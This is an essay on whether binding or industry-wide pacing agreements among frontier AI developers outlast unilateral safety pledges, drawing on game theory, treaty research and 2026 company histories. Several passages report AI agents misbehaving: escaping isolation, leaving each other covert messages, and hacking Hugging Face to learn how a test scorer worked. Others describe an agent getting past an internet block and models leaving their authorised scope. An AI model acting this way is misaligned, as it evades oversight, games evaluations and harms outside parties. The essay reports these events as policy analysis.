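# Do Industry-Wide or Legally Binding Pacing Agreements Among AI Developers Last Longer Than Unilateral Safety Pledges?

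## What a pacing agreement is, and what it means for a promise to last

A pacing agreement is a commitment by several frontier AI developers to common limits on how fast, or under what conditions, they advance. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A company can also slow down under a unilateral pledge, a promise about its future conduct that it makes and can change on its own. Companies have already backed out of some of these pledges. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Many people, including heads of AI companies, conclude that restraint will last only if it binds the whole industry.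 Whether they are right is partly a question of fact, and other industries have tried both kinds of promise for decades.

Two developments made the question urgent in 2026. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which can speed up progress because each model helps to make the next. No system could yet do this without people when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, but by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. How much progress could accelerate depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes. According to *The Dynamics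 of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time falls rapidly towards zero. The speed limit that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would set a minimum for that time, since developers would have to wait before using each new model to help build its successor.

The other development was the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round both barriers, left each other messages on an internal server for software packages,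 and on 11 July broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and no person had ordered it. OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity on 19 July, but the company had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Although this is a rival's forecast, OpenAI itself called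 the episode a "warning shot" and wrote of pacing capabilities when safety required it.

### The forms a commitment can take

Commitments differ first of all in who has to agree before a party can get out.

In a unilateral pledge, one developer commits to slow down and no other developer does. Anthropic, for example, currently keeps each new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with safety work exempt. It can end the practice at any time, and Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

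In a joint voluntary promise, several companies make the same commitment together, often in front of a government. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and that the White House said each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Each signatory can still withdraw on its own, but it would do so publicly, and its rivals would notice.

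An enforceable contract between companies removes that exit for as long as the contract runs, because a party that breaks it must answer to an arbitrator or a court. Such contracts between AI developers raise a competition-law problem, because rivals who agree to produce less, or later, can look much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a company can do plenty for safety without agreeing with its competitors on a speed.

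A national law applies whether or not a company consents. A legislature must act to change its text, but a regulator can often soften the law much sooner by postponing a deadline, granting exemptions or declining to enforce it. The law's direct reach is also limited, so an American statute does little about a model that a Chinese company trains in China.

A treaty can apply across borders, but it binds states, and it generally affects companies only through the national laws that implement it. A treaty is also not necessarily harder to leave than other agreements. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can build a system for checking each other. But that treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019, which no court could have prevented. If "binding" means enforceable by a court, an arbitrator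 or a regulator, some treaties are less binding than an ordinary commercial contract.

### Industry-wide is one thing, legally binding another

Calls for "binding, industry-wide" rules treat two properties as one, though a rule can have one without the other. "Industry-wide" describes who has made the commitment, and "binding" describes what happens to someone who breaks it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is neither industry-wide nor legally binding. The White House Accord comes close to being industry-wide, at least within the United States, but nobody can enforce it. An agreement can also be binding without covering the whole industry. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, a group of clothing brands signed a safety contract that an arbitrator could enforce, but Walmart and Gap did not join. Aviation safety rules are both industry-wide and binding, and they are one of the models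 Amodei has in mind when he asks for compulsory rules for frontier developers.

The mixed cases, which are either industry-wide or legally binding but not both, matter most for explaining why some commitments last. If every long-lived commitment had both properties and every short-lived one had neither, nobody could tell which property made the difference. Voluntary promises that cover a whole industry show what coverage achieves without legal enforcement, while contracts that cover half of an industry show whether enforcement can keep signatories to their commitments when competitors are free to undercut them.

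### Durability, depth and merit

Durability is how long a commitment keeps its content and the parties keep obeying it after doing so becomes burdensome. Durability in this sense can be checked against the record.

The simplest measure of how long a promise lasts is the time until it is first weakened. Weakening includes repeal, a postponed deadline, a narrower definition, a lapse in enforcement, or a new escape clause, which is a term that lets a party relax its commitment in stated circumstances, such as a rival's failure to match it. An ending that the parties fixed at the start does not count. Anthropic makes the related point that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without those terms, an observer cannot tell whether a company that resumes training has completed its pause or abandoned it.

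A promise may last ten years only because nobody had a reason to break it. Judging whether it is durable therefore requires knowing both how long it has lasted and whether any party kept it when that meant giving up revenue, a lead over competitors or a product it could have sold.

Another measure is who can change the commitment and by what procedure. A board can rewrite company policy in an afternoon, while a legislature needs a majority and usually months to change a law. Counting a difficult amendment procedure as durability in itself would make laws more durable by definition. The procedure is a possible cause of durability, and the other two measures show whether it had that effect.

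Depth, which is separate from duration, is how much a commitment changes what a party would have done anyway. A promise with no depth can last forever. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants Congress to impose one of 60 to 90 days, a gap that Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI*, citing Reuters. The longer wait looks four to six times as deep, but the true ratio may be higher or lower. It depends on how long a developer would have spent testing a new model before using it in research without any commitment, which outsiders do not know.

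Conditional promises are harder still to judge, because their depth depends on circumstances as well as wording. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. That is a fair description of the present, since the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until the others move, and it could stay in force for decades without being tested. But if several developers made the same offer, and someone built a way to check compliance, the same promise could require a very large sacrifice.

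A durable, deep commitment can still be a bad one. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, putting the pause into a law that was hard to repeal would have been a mistake, even though the commitment would have been very durable and deep. A party that weakens a commitment may be giving in to competition or correcting an error, and we can't tell which from the date of the change alone.

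### Three views of what makes restraint last

Some argue that restraint has to cover all AI developers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei, who signed it, has since argued that only a law can make the whole industry comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

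One claim about a company that slows down alone is that it will not keep it up. Another is that it would achieve little even if it did. Only the first is about durability. Anthropic argues the second in its paper on self-improvement, saying that a lone pause would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The second claim could be true and the first false, since a stubborn company might hold back for years while others advanced the frontier.

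A more hopeful view is that leading companies can improve their rivals' conduct by example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits who choose it for that reason tell the companies they turned down, and those companies take an interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. If this works, the benefits offset some of what a company gives up through restraint, and a unilateral pledge should last wherever keeping it gains the company staff or customers. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience of hiring, and he admits that although a company has more influence at the front of the field, its being there also speeds up the field. In at least one recent instance of imitation, Anthropic committed in September to admitting embedded evaluators, meaning independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access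 to a developer's systems and staff, and Altman said within days that OpenAI would do so too. This shows that a promise can spread quickly, but not how long it will hold. Amodei wants laws as well as leadership by example.

The third view is that collective restraint is either unworkable or a way to protect incumbents from competition. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles, and Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Critics such as Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, make the argument about incumbents. In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out.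 Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which addresses the complaint about their legal costs but not the complaint that large companies would write the rules.

Critics often argue both that collective restraint is unworkable and that it protects incumbents, but these arguments lead to opposite predictions. An unworkable agreement should collapse as soon as its members have to give something up, while one that protects incumbents should last a long time because they profit from it. A long-lived industry agreement is therefore weak evidence for the systemic view until someone has established what its members gave up.

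### What to look for in each case

The record of any commitment therefore has to include what it required of the parties against their own interest. Companies tend to accept enforceable rules most readily when the rules demand little of them, so simply counting the commitments that lasted would credit legal enforcement for durability that came from undemanding terms. It is just as important to record who could change the commitment, whether by formally amending it, delaying it or using an escape clause.

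Verification is how outsiders find out whether a party is keeping its commitment. The Hugging Face inquiry shows how partial it can be. Three outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information from their published account. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the earlier incidents during training fell outside their brief. There was no inquiry into Anthropic's recent decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and, as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company had seen the original date. But Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal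 risk, so securities law provided some of the missing outside check.

The remaining facts are what pressure each commitment came under, what happened to it, and when. Pressure might be a rival's launch, a fall in profits or a new government, and a commitment that has faced none of these is untested, whatever its legal form. Dates matter because the commitments differ so much in age. For example, a statute that has been in force for one year has not yet lasted longer than a pledge that was broken in its third year.

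## Why a single company's promise is under pressure, and what an agreement changes

A company that promises to hold back has to keep its promise while its rivals decide what to do, and the pressure on it depends on what it could gain or lose from each of their choices. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, offers a simple way to model this. Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, since neither pulls ahead and both run more risk. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows these invented payoffs from one company's side.

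| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

Racing gives a company a higher number in both columns, 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising beforehand to hold back changes none of the four numbers, so both still race. Trust doesn't help either, because a company gains 2 by racing if it is certain its rival will hold back, but only 1 if it expects its rival to race.

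*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied similar reasoning to AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety precautions. More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

The result that both sides race depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, makes the same point about its own payoff table, then disputes the order. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

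If one company binds itself by law to hold back whatever its rival does, its commitment is perfectly durable, but its payoff falls from 1 to 0 because the rival still races. A conditional commitment works better. If the company can bind itself to hold back if and only if its rival does, and the rival believes it, the rival gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea that a party can gain by giving up some of its own options. In this game, the result depends heavily on which options the company gives up. Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do so is usefully conditional, but nothing binds the company to it. An agreement between competitors makes each one's restraint conditional on the others'.

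### When repeated dealing is enough

Developers face this choice again and again, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Let w be the weight that a company puts on the next period's payoff, so that if w is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today. Suppose each company holds back for as long as the other does, but races for ever once it has seen the other race. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. A company facing it can compare two streams of payoffs:

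- Holding back for ever: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- Cheating now: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a company gains by cheating for one period, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops when the punishment starts.

With a weight of 0.5 or more, repetition makes it possible for two self-interested companies to hold back indefinitely without a law, a contract or a regulator. They can also race indefinitely, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. One purpose of an agreement is to get both companies to expect restraint from each other.

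In the game so far, each company learns within one period whether the other cheated. But a developer can train a model in secret, and its rivals may not find out until it is released. If detection takes L periods, a company that cheats collects 5 in each period before the punishment begins. The condition then becomes w^L ≥ 0.5, which means that payoffs one detection lag ahead must count for at least half as much as payoffs today. For a lag of six periods, w must be at least about 0.89.

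The weight w also has to reflect the chance that there will be no next period. A company that discounts the future by 5% per period has a w of 0.95 and will keep to the agreement even if cheating takes 13 periods to detect. If it also sees a 10% chance each period that somebody will win the race permanently, w falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and it will keep to the agreement only if cheating is detected within four periods. The prize for winning may also raise the payoff from cheating. If that payoff is 9 instead of 5, w must be at least 0.75 for the company to keep to the agreement, even when detection takes only one period.

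It is uncertain whether the AI race can end like this. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-off game, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. But they also take seriously the possibility of a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody wins outright. They think that treating the race as a one-off game makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are.

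Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the fixed payoffs with a model of AI development in which two firms each choose a speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can pace themselves at the speed of safety research, and all-out racing by both is no longer stable. For risks in between, either pattern can be stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down for a while, and 0.3448 if it races straight away. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

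Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they deploy a model. When the risk is moderate, pacing then survives only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough, because a firm that speeds up unseen can build a lead that its rival's response won't erase. Pacing survives any delay if the risk is high enough, and fails even with full openness if the risk is low enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. In their model, the evaluators wouldn't need any power to punish, because the rival punishes a firm by speeding up too. If that is right, verification can achieve some of what people usually expect from legal enforcement.

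More information isn't always safer, though. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk rises when teams know more about each other. But each team in that model chooses its precautions only once, so it can't use the information to respond to cheating later. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a different problem in a game where firms can stop for good. If the news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But faster news also gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms have only moderate confidence in each other's rationality, a modest improvement in detection can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

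### What a fine adds

A legally binding commitment lowers the payoff from racing. Suppose a regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching a company that races. A company gains 2 by racing while its rival complies, so a fine of 8 would cancel the gain on average (0.25 × 8 = 2), and a larger fine would make compliance the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator caught every violation, the break-even fine would be only 2. A fine of 8 is more than a company earns in its best period, and it deters a company less if the company can't pay all of it.

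A fine that is too small can lead one company to comply while the other races. With a fine of 6, the expected fine is 1.5. If its rival complies, a company will still race, because racing yields 3.5 and complying yields 3. If its rival races, the company does better to comply, because complying yields 0 and racing yields −0.5. In the stable outcome, the complying company gets 0 and the racing company gets 3.5, so the complying company has a strong reason to lobby for the law's repeal.

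Enforcement can also hold a company to a commitment that its rival never made. If the rival races anyway, the company gains only 1 by racing too, so a fine of 4 is enough to stop it. But the company would have been better off without the commitment, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The company may honor such a contract until it expires and then refuse to renew it.

Fines and repeated dealing can reinforce each other. Suppose the rival notices any breach within a period, but the regulator can prove only one in four. A fine of 4 for the breach that ends the agreement then cuts the expected payoff from cheating from 5 to 4. This lowers the weight a company must put on the next period for compliance to be worthwhile from 0.5 to 0.33. So a fine too weak to secure compliance on its own may still be useful.

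### Five promises instead of one

Adding companies to an agreement makes it more useful but also more likely to fail. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise through some difficult period. The chance that all five keep it is only 59% (0.9^5). If the agreement lapses as soon as one member breaks it, an average of about three companies will still be holding back at the end, compared with 4.5 if the five had made separate pledges that did not depend on one another.

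An agreement that needs every member to comply is therefore more fragile than a single pledge unless it makes each member more reliable. To last as often as one pledge does, it must raise each member's reliability from 90% to about 98%, cutting the risk that a member defects by four-fifths. Fines, quicker detection and the prospect of retaliation all reduce that risk, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether they reduce it enough.

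The agreement could instead tolerate one defector. At least four of the five companies keep their promises 92% of the time, slightly more often than one company alone does. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If so, an agreement that tolerates a defector could last for years and still fail at its purpose.

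The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each company keeps or breaks its promise independently. A change of government or a fall in the stock market would put pressure on all five companies at once, so their decisions would tend to match. If they always matched, the agreement would last 90% of the time, the same as a single pledge. Imitation is more of a problem for a tolerant agreement, since the other four may find their promises harder to keep once one company has left without penalty.

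Economists have studied how the number of countries in an environmental treaty affects cooperation. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce, so that members must have their own reasons to comply. Barrett found that these treaties can achieve little more than countries would without cooperating when many of them share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way, but that three are too many for some problems while 200 still count as small for others. Five AI developers are therefore not obviously too many, and whether they are depends on what they stand to gain by cheating.

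Recent work on AI leaves this question largely open. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may make the real race a game with many. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of developers. It concludes that violations are easier to see when there are few developers, but that each agreement still costs a lot to set up and verify.

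### When companies would rather hold back

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model of competition among AI developers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and take it to mean that each firm would like to slow down if the others do.

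If so, racing past a restrained rival is worth less than 5 to either company. Suppose the fear of a disaster lowers that payoff to 2 and the other numbers stay the same. A company now does best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2), and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each company can be willing to hold back without the threat of a fine, as long as it believes its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. At 50%, holding back and racing both have an average payoff of 1.5.

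The number of companies still matters in an assurance game. If holding back benefits a company only when all five do it, each must believe there is at least a 50% chance that the other four will all hold back. If those four decisions are independent, that means being about 84% confident in each company. An industry-wide agreement with good verification could create that confidence. A legal penalty would do little beyond adding to it, so in this game the case for covering the whole industry is much stronger than the case for making the agreement legally binding.

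The remarks at the forum are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, each company prefers joint restraint (a payoff of 3) to a joint race (a payoff of 1) and can honestly say so. The games differ in what a company would do once it was sure its rivals had stopped, and an executive's answer to a hypothetical question can't establish that.

Confidence may also be easy to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices; early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling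 behind also mattered. The risk in the experiment was private, whereas an AI disaster could ruin every company at once. Companies might therefore be more cautious than the players, although they would also have far more money at stake.

Customers and recruits can also change the game by rewarding caution. Under the original payoffs, an extra 2 for any company that holds back, whatever its rival does, would have the same effect as the fine of 8. Holding back would be at least as good as racing in both columns, so a unilateral pledge could last without an agreement. This is the hope behind Anthropic's "race to the top".

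With a reward of 1.5, one company can hold back indefinitely, because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get by joining the race. Its rival keeps racing, because 5 is better than 4.5. The cautious company's pledge therefore lasts but doesn't slow its rival.

It is hard to say how large such rewards are in practice. Askell and colleagues expect customers to pay more for safer products and note that many technology workers care about the social effects of what they build. But customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Both problems make the market's reward for caution smaller than the benefit to the public.

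### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

All these thresholds depend on how much a commitment requires of the parties, and the parties usually choose that themselves. In a much shallower agreement, each company might get 1.5 by complying, 1.6 by cheating, and 1 if the agreement breaks down. Complying would then be worthwhile for any company that puts a weight of at least 0.17 on the next period. Even a very impatient company would comply, and an observer who counted violations might conclude that AI companies keep their promises without enforcement. But that record would not show whether they would keep an agreement that required them to give up a lead.

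Scholars had found that states mostly obey treaties even when nobody enforces them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) objects that states can choose treaties they expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may reflect easy terms. Statisticians call this a selection problem. The paper illustrates it with a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a district that made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

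Their trade example quantifies how much punishment is needed to sustain deeper agreements. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would profit by breaking a treaty that lowers them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%. Deeper cuts would benefit both countries if they held, but they fail because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

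Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in real treaties. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it. When trade agreements became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also strengthened enforcement. Previously, a country accused of a violation could veto retaliation, but under the World Trade Organization retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to block it. Downs and colleagues call the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, and it also had the most compliance problems.

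The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit this argument less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and two others required deep cuts with no formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but they doubt that these three were as deep as they look, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. This doubt is reasonable, but it shows how much their argument depends on guesses about what would have happened without a treaty.

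Binding rules can look more durable than they are if their terms are easy to meet, but they can also look less durable because of where governments use them. If governments add penalties mainly to demanding rules, as happened with trade, binding rules will tend to be harder to keep than voluntary promises, and simply counting how many of each last will underrate the binding ones.

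## Promises and pauses by single companies: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic made the best-known unilateral pledge in AI in September 2023 and withdrew its central promise in February 2026. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never had to stop training a model because of that promise.

The pledge was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still lists among its voluntary commitments. In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set security and deployment standards for each. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to train models exceeded its ability to meet those standards. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe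 was imminent.

Anthropic's board could amend the policy without outside approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people who own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic also judged its own compliance.

Anthropic loosened the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it added a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. It would admit doing so publicly and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders it had to protect its models against. About a week later it applied its stricter safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. If a new escape clause counts as a weakening, the promise kept its original content for 13 months rather than 29.

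Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic no longer has to pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old promise, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models. In a passage quoted by Futurism, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

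Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames AI companies for the race that they now cite as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that he told Axios the companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, makes a similar complaint about what Anthropic has done since. According to Common Dreams, he pointed out that its lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws. Amodei has said that he intends to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose it in practice.

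Anthropic's argument isn't enough to explain why the promise was right in 2023 and wrong later, because a lone pause would have let less careful developers set the pace in 2023 too. But the prospect of regulation had changed. Supporters of voluntary policies had hoped that governments would model rules for all developers on them, and by early 2026 the United States had no such federal rules. Anthropic's models had also become much more capable, which made it more likely that the promise would soon constrain the company.

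The new condition also works badly in a close race. Suppose three developers are within weeks of each other, each thinks its next model is dangerous, and each has adopted Anthropic's condition. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer to wait together. The condition requires a pause mainly when pausing would hurt the company least, because it is far enough ahead to stop and still be first. Anthropic later said that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do so. That statement covers a close race, but it is only an expectation.

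Version 3.0 did give outsiders more to examine. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on unpublished company data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On the same day, 5 November, METR published a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the study's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

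Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An outside body could now tell the public that Anthropic had probably crossed a limit it had set for itself, but only Anthropic could decide whether it agreed and how to respond.

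### Clauses that tie restraint to rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added provisions about rivals' conduct to their policies about a year before version 3.0. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

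Google DeepMind made a more conditional commitment. When it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it described its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Outsiders can see when a rival releases a model, so they may be able to tell whether OpenAI's clause applies. They can't easily tell whether Anthropic has a "significant" lead, especially when the strongest models are unreleased. Other companies can trigger Google DeepMind's clause by doing nothing. OpenAI's clause is therefore the hardest to abuse, although its minimum standard falls whenever a less careful company releases something dangerous.

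The clauses also make the three policies depend on one another. One careless developer near the frontier could give OpenAI grounds to lower its safeguards and Google DeepMind grounds not to adopt its own. It could also eliminate the lead that would oblige Anthropic to pause. The companies never signed an agreement, but their separate pledges have an agreement's main weakness, that one developer's conduct can release the others, without its mutual monitoring or penalties.

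The companies can change these clauses as easily as they wrote them. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in September 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

### What the companies held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that they could have continued, although no rival had agreed to stop with them.

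On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking capability, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) that prepares its models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with restrictions on advanced hacking requests.

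The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

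On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they had acted without knowing what standards their rivals were applying. They did not say whether the pause, which had begun more than nine weeks earlier, had ended. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators cover its largest reinforcement learning run so far and the behaviour of models in internal use. This could mean that some of the paused work had restarted, but the evaluators could also be examining records from before the pause.

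Anthropic's first pauses followed incidents involving its own models. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. By 31 August it had halted external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It kept releasing models during this period, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

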